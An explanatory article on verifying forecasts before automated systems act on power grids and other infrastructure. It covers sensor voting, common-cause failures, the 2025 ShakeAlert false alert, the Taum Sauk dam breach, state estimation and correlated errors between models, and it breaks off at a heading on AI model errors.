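# Checking an autonomous system's predictions before it acts on infrastructure

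## What does it mean to act on infrastructure because of a prediction?

Power grids, flood defences, railways, dams and cloud computing networks run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and gates. Much of this technology has acted without a person for decades. For example, a protective relay opens a circuit breaker when it measures a fault on a power line, long before anyone in a control room could read the alarm. The relay responds to a fault that has already happened, but other systems respond to a forecast, such as that a line will overload or a river will rise. The software then either tells an operator or adjusts the equipment itself.

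Operators act on predictions because they usually have more options before a failure than during one. But a prediction may be wrong, and the action may be impossible to undo. Water released because of a mistaken flood forecast, for example, can't be recovered. Engineers therefore add checks before the system acts. They confirm the measurements, look for a second prediction that could have disagreed with the first, test the proposed action in a simulation, and ask for approval from someone with the authority to refuse. These checks sometimes take longer than the time available.

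### One power line, twenty minutes

A high-voltage line, such as one that carries power from a group of wind farms to a town, has a limit because current heats the metal and makes it expand. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) describes how these limits work on the French grid, which the company RTE runs. In normal operation, the flow must always stay within the limit. After an incident such as the loss of a power station, a line may exceed its limit for a short time, in the paper's example by 15 megawatts (MW) for one minute. If the overload is still there when the time runs out, the line disconnects automatically. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn.

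*Congestion management within a multi-service scheduling coordination scheme for large battery storage* (2018) describes two lines in a zone in western France with a permanent summer rating of 70 MW, a long-term rating of 81 MW and an immediate rating of 101 MW. In the paper's data, the flow across the zone averages 34.6 MW and peaks at 83.2 MW.

Suppose a line with a permanent rating of 70 MW is carrying 62 MW at two o'clock. The figures from here on are illustrative. Meters at the substations supply the *measurement*. A model combines the readings with a wind forecast to produce the *prediction* that the line will carry 78 MW at 2:20. To prevent the overload, the software then generates a *proposed action*, which is to turn down one of the wind farms. Grid engineers call this curtailment.

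The *checks* come next. They cover whether the meters are right, whether another forecast agrees, how the curtailment would affect nearby lines, and whether the grid would stay within its limits if any one component failed after the change (N-1 security). If the results are good, the dispatcher on duty gives or refuses *approval*. *Execution* follows. Straub and colleagues estimate that a curtailment order takes 45 seconds to have an effect, compared with one second for a battery. Afterwards, in the *review*, engineers compare what happened with the model's forecast.

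Because of those 45 seconds, an order that leaves the control room after 2:19:15 arrives too late. Everything from the first doubt about a meter to the dispatcher's decision therefore has to happen within a little over 19 minutes.

### Two predictions, two checks

At two o'clock the dispatcher is relying on two predictions. They are easy to confuse, but either can be right while the other is wrong. The do-nothing forecast is that the line will carry 78 MW at 2:20 if nobody intervenes. The action forecast is that turning down the wind farm by 20 MW will bring the line to 68 MW.

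The arithmetic of the action forecast shows how. Straub and colleagues calculate the flow on a line after an action as the flow before it plus, for each place where the injected power changes, the change multiplied by a factor:

new flow = old flow + Σ (factor × change in injected power)

The factor is the share of each extra megawatt injected at that place that ends up on that line. If it is 0.5 for our wind farm, a cut of 20 MW takes 10 MW off the line, and 78 becomes 68. But suppose a neighbouring line, also with a limit of 70, is carrying 66 MW, and its factor for the same wind farm is −0.3 because the farm's output was reducing the flow there. The cut adds 6 MW to that line and takes it to 72. No other size of cut works, because the threatened line needs a cut of at least 16 MW, which already puts the neighbour at 70.8. The dispatcher has to find a different wind farm or a battery, even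 though the do-nothing forecast was perfect.

Something similar happened in northern Germany on 4 November 2006. The grid operator E.ON Netz had planned to switch off a 380-kilovolt line in the early hours of 5 November. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) of UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, the companies involved had properly prepared the outage for that time. E.ON Netz then changed the time, told neighbouring operators very late, and did not prepare and check the new plan.

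EPRG (2024), the energy policy research group at Cambridge, gives a timeline of the evening. At 9:30 pm E.ON's staff concluded from experience, without an N-1 analysis, that the grid would be secure without the line. Later analysis showed they were wrong. They switched the line off at 9:38, and warnings of high flows appeared within minutes. At 10:07 the neighbouring operator RWE rang about an alarm on an overloaded line. E.ON's staff decided, again without a simulation, to connect a busbar (a conductor in a substation where several lines meet), expecting the current to fall by 80 amperes, but it rose. Within minutes the European grid had split into three islands, disrupting the supply to more than 15 million households, according to NS Energy's summary of the findings.

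E.ON's two bad predictions that evening were both action forecasts, or predictions of what an action would do. The overload at 10:07 was real, and nobody needed a better forecast of it. Confirming the overload would not have exposed the mistake about the busbar.

A forecast of what will happen if the system does nothing needs different checks from a forecast of what will happen if it acts. For a do-nothing forecast, operators can confirm the measurements, compare it with an independent forecast, and track its accuracy over months. For an action forecast, they need to run a simulation on an up-to-date model of the grid, then check the meters after the action takes effect. The result of an action also depends on what other people do. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which a grid's performance began to decline as more of its operators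 got AI, partly because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. Although this result comes from simulations rather than operating records, it is a reason to doubt an action forecast that assumes everyone else's behavior will stay the same.

Once the dispatcher acts, nobody can observe whether the do-nothing forecast was right. If the line carries 68 MW at 2:20, reviewers can only estimate that it would otherwise have carried 78 MW. A system that acts on most of its forecasts therefore leaves little direct evidence of how accurate they were.

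### False action and missed action

A false action is an intervention the system should not have made, and a missed action is one it should have made but didn't. Protection engineers, who design relays, call resistance to false action "security", which here is unrelated to cybersecurity, and resistance to missed action "dependability". In our example, a false action wastes some wind power, while a missed action may lead to the loss of the line and perhaps the lines around it.

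Many extra checks reduce either false alarms or missed events, but not both. Suppose a model raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods and misses 5% of real overloads. Engineers add a second model with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, and let the system act only when both raise an alarm. False alarms fall from 1% to 0.01%, but either model can now block a necessary action, so missed overloads rise from 5% to 9.75%. If the system instead acts when either model raises an alarm, misses fall to 0.25% and false alarms rise to 1.99%.

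Delay also makes the system more likely to miss actions that are needed. A dispatcher who takes 20 minutes to approve a curtailment that was needed sooner has in effect refused it. Unlike other checks, those that bring in better information, such as a more accurate meter reading or wind forecast, can reduce both missed actions and unnecessary ones. It helps to ask whether a proposed check adds information or only another opportunity to reject the action.

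### Four degrees of authority

How much harm a bad forecast can do depends on what the software may do with it. There are four broad arrangements:

- Advise. The software shows a forecast or a recommendation, and a person does everything else.
- Act after approval. The software prepares the command and sends it once a person agrees.
- Act unless vetoed. The software announces what it is about to do, waits for a set time, and goes ahead if nobody objects.
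- Act alone within limits. Nobody decides at the time. Somebody has decided beforehand which actions the software may take and under which conditions, which amounts to advance approval.

A person can stop the action in both of the middle two, but they differ when the dispatcher is too busy to respond. Software that needs approval won't act, so a correct forecast leads to a missed action, while software that acts unless vetoed will go ahead even if the forecast was wrong, resulting in a false action.

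There are also finer scales. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a September 2026 article from the German professional publisher Haufe, mentions six levels for grid operation, from manual control to full automation, which the German engineering society VDE ETG set out in 2020. The article itself advises ignoring the word "agent" and looking at access rights. A control-room "agent" from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST can only read data in its pilots, so it is in effect an assistant, while a more mundane tool in a grid company's planning department writes to the planning data. The article suggests asking what a step can change, how often it runs, whether someone can reverse it before it does damage, and whether anyone can verify the situation beforehand and trace the result afterwards.

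In ETN's interview *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania in Finland also wants AI to present a plan for undoing a change before it makes one. Lindfors expects companies to start with narrow limits and loosen them as things go well, but knew of no Finnish operational-technology site where AI makes changes without human approval.

### How much time there is

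The time available rules out some of these arrangements. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025), a presentation on RTE's automatic controllers, divides grid operation into three layers: protection within milliseconds, control within seconds, and optimisation over minutes to days. Other infrastructure has its own timescales. The table gives typical orders of magnitude.

| Time available | Example | What fits between prediction and act |
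|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A relay disconnects a faulty power line | Only the logic inside the devices |
| Seconds | An earthquake warning stops trains | Agreement between sensors, but no human decision |
| Minutes | A dispatcher relieves a power line | A simulation, a phone call, an approval |
| Hours | A storm barrier closes before a surge | New forecasts and a decision by the duty team |
| Days | A reservoir releases water before a flood | Several forecast models and talks with people downstream |

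A relay has to act before anyone could approve the action, so its designers have to decide everything in advance. A reservoir operator who has four days to act should use some of that time to get a second forecast.

### AI in control rooms in late 2026

Most of the AI systems that grid companies now describe only advise operators. The best-documented case is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid. Its staff must check every request to take a line or a generator out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, 2025) presented a pilot in which a language-model tool would flag anomalies in these requests and recommend next steps, while operators would still make the final decision.

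Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the tool was in production by the 2026 meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society. The tool analyses more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, and reviewers still make the final decision. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the tool, gives figures for its speed but not for how often it misses a bad request.

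Other tools help plan the grid and are less directly involved in operating it. At the US utility Duke Energy, AI agents prepare data for studies of new grid connections. Conventional simulation software then does the analysis, and engineers make the final decisions. The supplier, Amazon Web Services, said the agents had cut about two weeks of manual work to hours, T&D World reported in 2026. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same kind of planning.

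A Siemens Energy project comes closer to live control. Its software is meant to generate and rank safe switching options, but operators will review each one before any switching takes place. The project was a first-phase research award when POWER described it in July 2026. In China, an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" assisted a human dispatcher in Jiaxing in dealing with a fault hours after a typhoon on 30 July 2025 (China Daily, 2025).

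The reasons for holding back are partly technical and partly legal. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a set of slides from a US national laboratory in June, lists extreme cases that no model has trained on and a shortage of training data caused by confidentiality agreements. Gao Hongchao, who works on a Chinese national project on virtual power plants, told Dialogue Earth in 2026 that current law cannot assign responsibility for an AI tool's errors, and that dispatchers mostly use AI to assist their decisions.

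Some systems act alone. The clearest example is NAZA, the controller that Parisot describes, which manages an area of about ten substations on RTE's 63- and 90-kilovolt lines. It uses model predictive control, in which the software calculates the best series of orders over a short horizon, sends the first, measures the result and calculates again. In the 2018 design by Straub and colleagues, the controller could act every two seconds, and its calculations extrapolated the latest changes in supply and demand. Almost all of its predicting was therefore action forecasting. An early design abstract, *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, leaves N-1 analysis and preventive measures to a higher-level scheduler.

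RTE (2026) counts 18 NAZA controllers in operation after adding ten in 2024. *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025), by the French regulator CRE, counts 15 at the end of 2024, up from three two years earlier, and sets a target of ten more in each of 2025 and 2026. If RTE keeps to that target, between 35 and 38 will be running by the end of 2026. Japan also curtails renewable output automatically to relieve its lines, according to *Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure* (Ogasawara, Ohno et al., 2026). But NAZA uses equations for the flow on each line, not patterns that a model has learned from past data, so its record is weak evidence of how a learning system would behave with the same authority.

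The one possible case of an agent acting without human approval comes from Xinchang County in eastern China. On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged, an agent that State Grid Zhejiang had built with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five distribution lines. This ended a reverse flow of power, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The article, from China's state news agency, describes the response as instant but does not mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands.

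## How are the measurements behind a prediction confirmed?

The forecast that the line will carry 78 MW at 2:20 starts from a meter reading of 62 MW at 2:00. If the meter reads 10 MW too high, the forecast is probably about 10 MW too high too. The line would stay below its 70 MW limit, and the dispatcher would turn down a wind farm unnecessarily. A better forecasting model wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the meter reading.

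Engineers catch bad readings mainly by installing several sensors and comparing their readings, or by checking whether readings from different places fit the laws of physics. Both methods work well when one sensor is wrong, but much less well when several are wrong in the same way.

### Voting among sensors

A *channel* is a sensor together with the wiring and logic that turn its reading into a decision. In a voting system, the equipment acts only when a set number of channels vote to act. In a "one-out-of-two" system, a vote from either of the two channels is enough.

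Suppose the channels err independently, and each misses a real event with probability p and raises a false alarm in quiet conditions with probability q.

Two channels involve the same trade-off as the pair of overload models. Here, p is the probability that a channel misses an event and q is the probability that it gives a false alarm, and the channels are assumed to err independently. A one-out-of-two system, which acts when either channel signals, misses an event with probability p² and acts falsely with probability 2q − q². A two-out-of-two system, which acts only when both signal, misses an event with probability 2p − p² and acts falsely with probability q².

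A two-out-of-three system misses an event if at least two channels miss it. Three pairs of channels could do this, as *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* sets out. If each channel independently misses an event with probability p, the probability that a given pair misses it while the remaining channel works is p²(1 − p), and the probability that all three miss it is p³. The total is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. The same reasoning gives the chance of a false action.

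| Arrangement | Missed action | False action | Missed, if p = 1% | False, if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | p | q | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | p² | 2q − q² | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | 2p − p² | q² | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | 3p² − 2p³ | 3q² − 2q³ | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three is the only arrangement here that beats a single channel on both kinds of error. It costs a third sensor, and the process industry commonly pays for one, according to *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020). (These figures are the chance of an error given that an event is or isn't happening. How often an alarm is right also depends on how rare the events are.)

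The advantage lasts only while all three channels work. If one sticks at "danger", either of the other two can trigger the action, as in a one-out-of-two system. If it sticks at "normal", both of the others must agree, as in two-out-of-two. Until someone notices the stuck channel, the chance of a false alarm in the first case, or of a missed danger in the second, is 1.99% instead of 0.03%.

Dead channels are fairly common in outdoor equipment. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), reports that about 30% of its seismic stations need maintenance in an average month. Some need only a software update, but others have severed cables or broken solar panels.

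### When the sensors fail together

The figure of 0.03% holds only if the channels fail independently. In practice they may share a power supply, a communications link, or a technician who calibrates them all with the same faulty instrument. If several channels fail for a shared reason like these, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines this as the failure of two or more items from a single shared cause, close enough in time that the system may not perform its task. Other fields word the definition differently, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* notes that almost five decades of analysis have not produced an agreed one.

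The most widely used way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause. The model splits p into a shared part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. In the standard version, a shared failure takes out every channel at once, as Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain. Voting therefore reduces only the independent part. For two-out-of-three, the chance of a missed action is approximately:

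βp + 3((1 − β)p)² − 2((1 − β)p)³

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the shared part is 0.1%. The independent part of each channel's failures is 0.9%, which voting reduces to 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, and the shared part makes up about four-fifths of it. This total is four times what it would be if the channels failed independently.

Adding more sensors barely helps. A three-out-of-five system with the same β would still miss 0.10% of events, because extra sensors don't reduce the failures that all the sensors share. Halving β to 5% while keeping three sensors lowers this to about 0.08%. The money for two extra sensors may therefore be better spent on a separate power supply or a sensor of a different type.

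Data sheets don't list β, and shared failures are so rare that a single site has few of its own to count. Engineers therefore usually estimate β from features of the design, such as how far apart the channels are. The 0.12% is only as accurate as that estimate. False actions can also have shared causes, possibly with a different β. One such false action set off phones across northern California in 2025.

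### A false action: ShakeAlert, 4 December 2025

ShakeAlert is the earthquake early warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington. Its software detects the first, weaker waves of an earthquake and sends a warning before the strong shaking arrives. The warnings go to phones and to computers that can slow or stop trains. No person checks a warning before it is sent, because there are only seconds to spare.

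On the morning of 4 December 2025, the system sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The alert reached phones as far away as San Francisco, but there had been no earthquake. ShakeAlert's (2025) automatic summary of the event lists five stations as the basis for the final message.

Five sensors were enough under the rule in force, which required data from at least four, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, as one of the system's scientists explained in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). According to ShakeAlert's technical description, its fastest algorithm needs at least four stations to detect the first waves, and they must make up at least 40% of the stations nearby. Another algorithm needs four neighbouring stations to record shaking above a set strength. The 40% condition is useful because it also takes into account nearby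 stations that detect nothing, which should be few in a real earthquake.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) describes what went wrong at each of the five stations. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. The seismometer at the fourth station malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise.

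Graff (2025) reports in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that preliminary findings pointed to a faulty power system at one Nevada station, which disrupted data transmission. A project scientist at Berkeley told Graff that the software should have discarded the bad data but didn't.

If we count causes instead of stations, there were three sources of evidence, one fewer than the minimum. The shared fault supplied only three of the four stations required for an alert, and an unrelated error supplied the fourth. But a large network nearly always has a station that is broken or next to a building site, so requiring four stations offers much less protection once three of them share a fault. The standard beta-factor model leaves out such cases because it assumes that a shared fault affects every channel or none.

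The rule's record before that day was good. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reports more than 170 real alerts since 2019 and quotes the operations lead calling this the first entirely false one. Staff on watch checked the data and removed the event from the website, but only after the alert had gone out.

Operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations afterwards. In its January statement, USGS said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. It didn't mention changing the four-station minimum. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, list the handling of spurious triggers among the issues that an earlier, real magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino had revealed.

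Further errors followed in 2026. In March the USGS's automated detection system reported several earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 that never happened, although this time no phones sounded, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). In June a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California set off phone alerts around Reno, more than 180 miles away, because the initial estimate of its size was too high.

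Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said of the June alert that an unnecessary alert is better than a missed one (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). That seems right for phones, where a false alert only frightens people. A company that would shut down a plant in response to the same alert might want more confirmation first.

For the first five seconds of an alert, ShakeAlert limits the warning to a radius of 100 kilometres, because early estimates often rely on only a few stations. The delay allows time for more confirmation before the warning goes to people further away, who can wait because the shaking takes longer to reach them.

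New sensors could also help. The Nevada laboratory and USGS are planning to extend ShakeAlert to the state and will ask Congress for construction money in the 2028 fiscal year, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026). With more stations nearby, a handful of faulty ones would be less likely to reach 40%. In California, researchers are testing fibre-optic cables as earthquake detectors, including a 52-kilometre cable under the sea off Monterey. The cables are mainly meant to improve offshore detection, but they are also unlikely to fail for the same reason as a seismometer on land.

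### A missed action: Taum Sauk, 14 December 2005

The Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri stored energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir. The reservoir had no spillway, so water would go over the wall if the pumps ran too long. The plant's owner, AmerenUE, had therefore installed one system to stop the pumps at the right level and another as a backup. On 14 December 2005, neither system stopped the pumps in time.

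The main system measured the water level with three pressure sensors, all hanging in the same plastic pipe. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent investigation for the US energy regulator FERC, explains that AmerenUE had not bolted the pipe to the concrete because the bolts would have pierced a new waterproof liner. The pipe's fastenings deteriorated and it moved, so the sensors gave readings that were too low. By December AmerenUE had taken one sensor out of service. The software averaged the other two, but this didn't correct the error because both had moved with the pipe.

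AmerenUE knew about some of this. According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), waves went over the wall on 25 September, and staff then adjusted the readings. In early October they discovered that the pipe was loose and lowered the level at which the pumps would stop by two feet. This correction relied on the error staying about the same, but by 13 December the sensors were reading 4.2 feet (1.3 metres) too low.

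The backup consisted of two probes near the top of the wall, which would complete a circuit when water touched them. In the original design, either probe could stop the pumps. In December 2004 AmerenUE changed the logic so that both had to be wet for 60 seconds. This turned a one-out-of-two system into a two-out-of-two system. In our example with 1% errors, that change raises the chance of a missed action from 0.01% to 1.99%.

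The position of the probes was an even bigger problem. Someone had raised them, and after the disaster investigators found the upper one at an elevation of 1,597.7 feet, while the lowest part of the wall was at 1,597.0 feet. FERC noted that water would already be flowing over the wall by the time it reached the probes. Even the original voting logic couldn't have prevented that. AmerenUE reported that both probes had passed tests in autumn 2004, but those tests covered the original heights and logic.

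The first pump stopped automatically at 4:39 that morning. An operator stopped the second by hand at 5:15, when the screen showed a water level of 1,593.7 feet, just below the limit for automatic shutoff. Hendron and colleagues estimate that the water had actually reached about 1,597.7 feet. The dam gave way at about the same time, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home and badly damaged the park.

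A separate gauge had shown the error the day before. It measured the pressure in the penstock, the pipe between the reservoir and the turbines, which also indicated the water level. Early in 2005 the gauge and the reservoir sensors had agreed closely. At 5:50 on the morning of 13 December, the gauge indicated 1,595.9 feet and the reservoir sensors 1,591.7. An hour and a half later, after the level had dropped 10 feet, the readings still differed by 4.2 feet.

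The penstock gauge was useful as a check on the reservoir sensors because it wasn't in the loose pipe, although it was less precise and its readings needed correction while the pumps were running. To confirm a reading, a rough instrument that can give a different result is more useful than another precise one that will move with the first. Automatically comparing the gauge with the sensors whenever the pumps were idle could have caught the problem a day early.

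### Checking readings against physical laws

The comparison at Taum Sauk works because the water in the reservoir determines the pressure in the pipe below. Grid operators use the same idea on a much larger scale. The power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so a wrong reading on one line will usually conflict with readings elsewhere.

The method is called state estimation. The "state" is the voltage at every substation, including its timing relative to the others, and from it software can calculate the flow on every line. Operators normally have more readings than they need to work out the state. The software looks for the state that fits all of them best, by making this sum as small as possible:

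J = Σ ((reading − calculated value) / typical meter error)²

A residual is the gap between a reading and its calculated value. If the residuals, taken together, are larger than ordinary meter errors would explain, at least one reading is probably bad.

Suppose two wind farms, A and B, supply all the power on our 62 MW line. A produces 40 MW and B produces 22 MW. Each farm and each end of the line has a meter with a typical error of 1 MW. If we ignore losses, both line meters should show the combined output of A and B. Suppose the meter at the near end then goes wrong and reads 72 MW.

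| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| Farm B | 22 | 24 | −2 |
| Line, near end | 72 | 66 | +6 |
| Line, far end | 62 | 66 | −4 |

J is 4 + 4 + 36 + 16 = 60. With four readings and two unknowns, ordinary errors would push J above 9.2 only 1% of the time, so something is wrong. The software then compares each residual with its normal size. The near-end meter stands out most, so the software removes its reading and recalculates. The other three readings now fit perfectly, and the estimate for the line returns to 62 MW.

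But suppose that after maintenance a technician enters the same wrong scaling factor for all four meters, and each one reads 10% too high. Farm A now shows 44 MW, farm B shows 24.2 MW, and both line meters show 68.2 MW. The numbers add up, so every residual is zero and the readings pass the test. The dispatcher's forecast then starts from a flow that is about 6 MW too high. We can use state estimation to check that the readings describe a possible state of the grid, but readings with consistent errors can also describe one. Deliberately falsified readings can pass for the same reason, if they are consistent with each other.

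The test is also weak where meters are scarce. If farm B and the far end of the line had no meters, there would be two readings for two unknowns, and some state would fit them exactly however wrong they were. The calculation also depends on which breakers are open. If the software has one breaker's status wrong, correct readings may look bad, and it may discard the reading that would have shown an overload.

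Comparing the set with an outside reading would reveal the scaling error. That reading could come from a meter that the owner of farm A calibrates separately, and the dispatcher has enough time to phone for it in the 19 minutes left.

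## When does a second model or a second team count as independent confirmation?

Even if the owner of farm A confirms that the line was carrying 62 MW at two o'clock, the forecast of 78 MW at 2:20 may be wrong, because the model may handle that afternoon's weather badly. The obvious check is replication, which means producing the prediction again with another run, model, data source or team.

A second forecast near 78 MW will probably make the dispatcher more confident. That confidence is justified to the extent that the second forecast was likely to come out differently if the first was wrong. Two forecasts with the same weakness will often agree even when both are wrong, as the pressure sensors in the loose pipe at Taum Sauk did.

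### What each kind of second forecast can reveal

The table runs roughly from the least revealing kind of replication to the most revealing.

| Second forecast | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it will usually repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | Random variation between runs, or a computer fault | Anything the model has learned wrongly |
| A differently trained model, same data | Quirks of one model's design or training | Gaps and errors in the shared data |
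| A model of another kind, such as physics equations instead of learned patterns | Weaknesses typical of one method | Wrong inputs that both models use |
| A model with separate data | A faulty meter or a bad wind forecast | A wrong assumption about what to predict |
| A separate team with its own model, data and assumptions | A planned outage that the first team left out | Mistakes that most experts make |

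A second model or team may not provide independent confirmation. For example, a separate team that uses the same wind forecast and model adds little more than a rerun would.

Many forecasting models give the same answer every time they receive the same inputs, so rerunning them only shows that the computer worked. Others include some randomness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes 15 small language models that repeatedly estimated quantities. For a given question and set of runs, the same model's answers varied only by chance around an error common to those answers. More reruns therefore give a better estimate of the model's typical answer, but they don't show whether that answer is right.

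Training a different model on the same data helps more, but the models can still share much of their error. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs. For the large-scale pressure pattern, all ten shared about 50% of the error variance one day ahead and about 62% eight days ahead. Ten equally good models with unrelated errors would have shared about 10%. The average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.51 and 0.60. At a correlation of 0.55, averaging two equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by 12%, compared with 29% if the errors were unrelated.

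Some of this shared error comes from the weather, which no model can predict perfectly. But the ten models also had a weakness that Garg and colleagues attribute to training. Five days before the peak of the February 2021 freeze in Texas, all of them underestimated the cold. For each additional standard deviation of cold, the forecasts fell short by another 0.34 to 0.56 standard deviations. A grid operator who compared two of these models would have seen two forecasts that were both too mild.

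Garg and colleagues didn't include a physics model, but there is some evidence from elsewhere that one might have done better. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes an AI model that forecast weekly sea levels well at each of eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, but its forecasts of how levels at the gauges would vary together were worse than random draws from past records. This matters when planning for floods in several places at once. In experiments with a simplified atmosphere, the same flaw appeared in AI models but not in physics models, and more training data didn't fix it.

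*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) reports that combining an AI forecast with the UK Met Office's physics-based forecast improved predictions of temperature and wind speed. The improvement was largest where the two forecasts had different kinds of error.

Even a physics model can't correct a bad input, such as a mistaken wind forecast that both models use. To find that mistake in advance, the dispatcher needs a wind forecast from another source or readings from the wind farms.

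Separate teams often make similar choices too. During the pandemic, 28 models contributed to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging them would have cut the error by 97% if they had been unbiased and their errors unrelated. The actual reduction was 34%, less than the 50% that two unbiased models with unrelated errors would have achieved. Many of the models belonged to a few families whose members had almost identical errors, with correlations often above 0.95.

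### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of separate teams comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs in the A310's wing-flap controls. Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

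Engineers calculated the benefit of multi-version programming by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on another million tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

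Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such tests, based on the paper's test statistic. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

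Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as other students.

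The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that the method never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed their work. A 2026 repeat with AI programmers supports their main finding.

### Why separate work fails on the same cases

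Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently can still fail together simply because some situations are harder than others.

For each situation, imagine all the programs that competent teams might write, and take the share of them that would fail. That share is the failure rate for the situation. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail there is the failure rate squared. Averaging over all situations gives:

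chance that both fail = (mean failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across situations

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose two forecasting models do well on ordinary days, which make up 90% of cases, and badly on the other 10%, such as stormy days.

| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
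| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One given model fails | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Both fail | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.10% |

If the two models failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 1.09% squared, or about 0.012%. The actual rate is 0.10%, more than eight times as high. When the first model fails, the second also fails in about 9% of cases, instead of 1%. Almost all joint failures happen on the hard days, when the dispatcher most needs a second opinion.

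For very reliable programs the gap can be far larger. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails in 2 of every 10,000 cases. If five such programs failed independently, a majority vote among them would fail over 100,000 times less often than one program. With the shared difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, the vote fails only about 100 times less often. They also showed that in cases where more than half of all programs fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail.

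The formula assumes that both models tend to fail in the same situations. For two different kinds of model, we replace the variance with the covariance between their failure rates, and the first term with the product of their mean failure rates. The covariance can be negative, which makes a joint failure less likely than independence would predict. Suppose a physics model also fails 10% of the time in a tenth of cases, but the learned model rarely fails in any of those cases. The chance that both fail drops to about 0.002%. An operator may therefore do better with a second model that is slightly less accurate overall but reliable where the first one is weak.

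### How alike are the errors of AI models?

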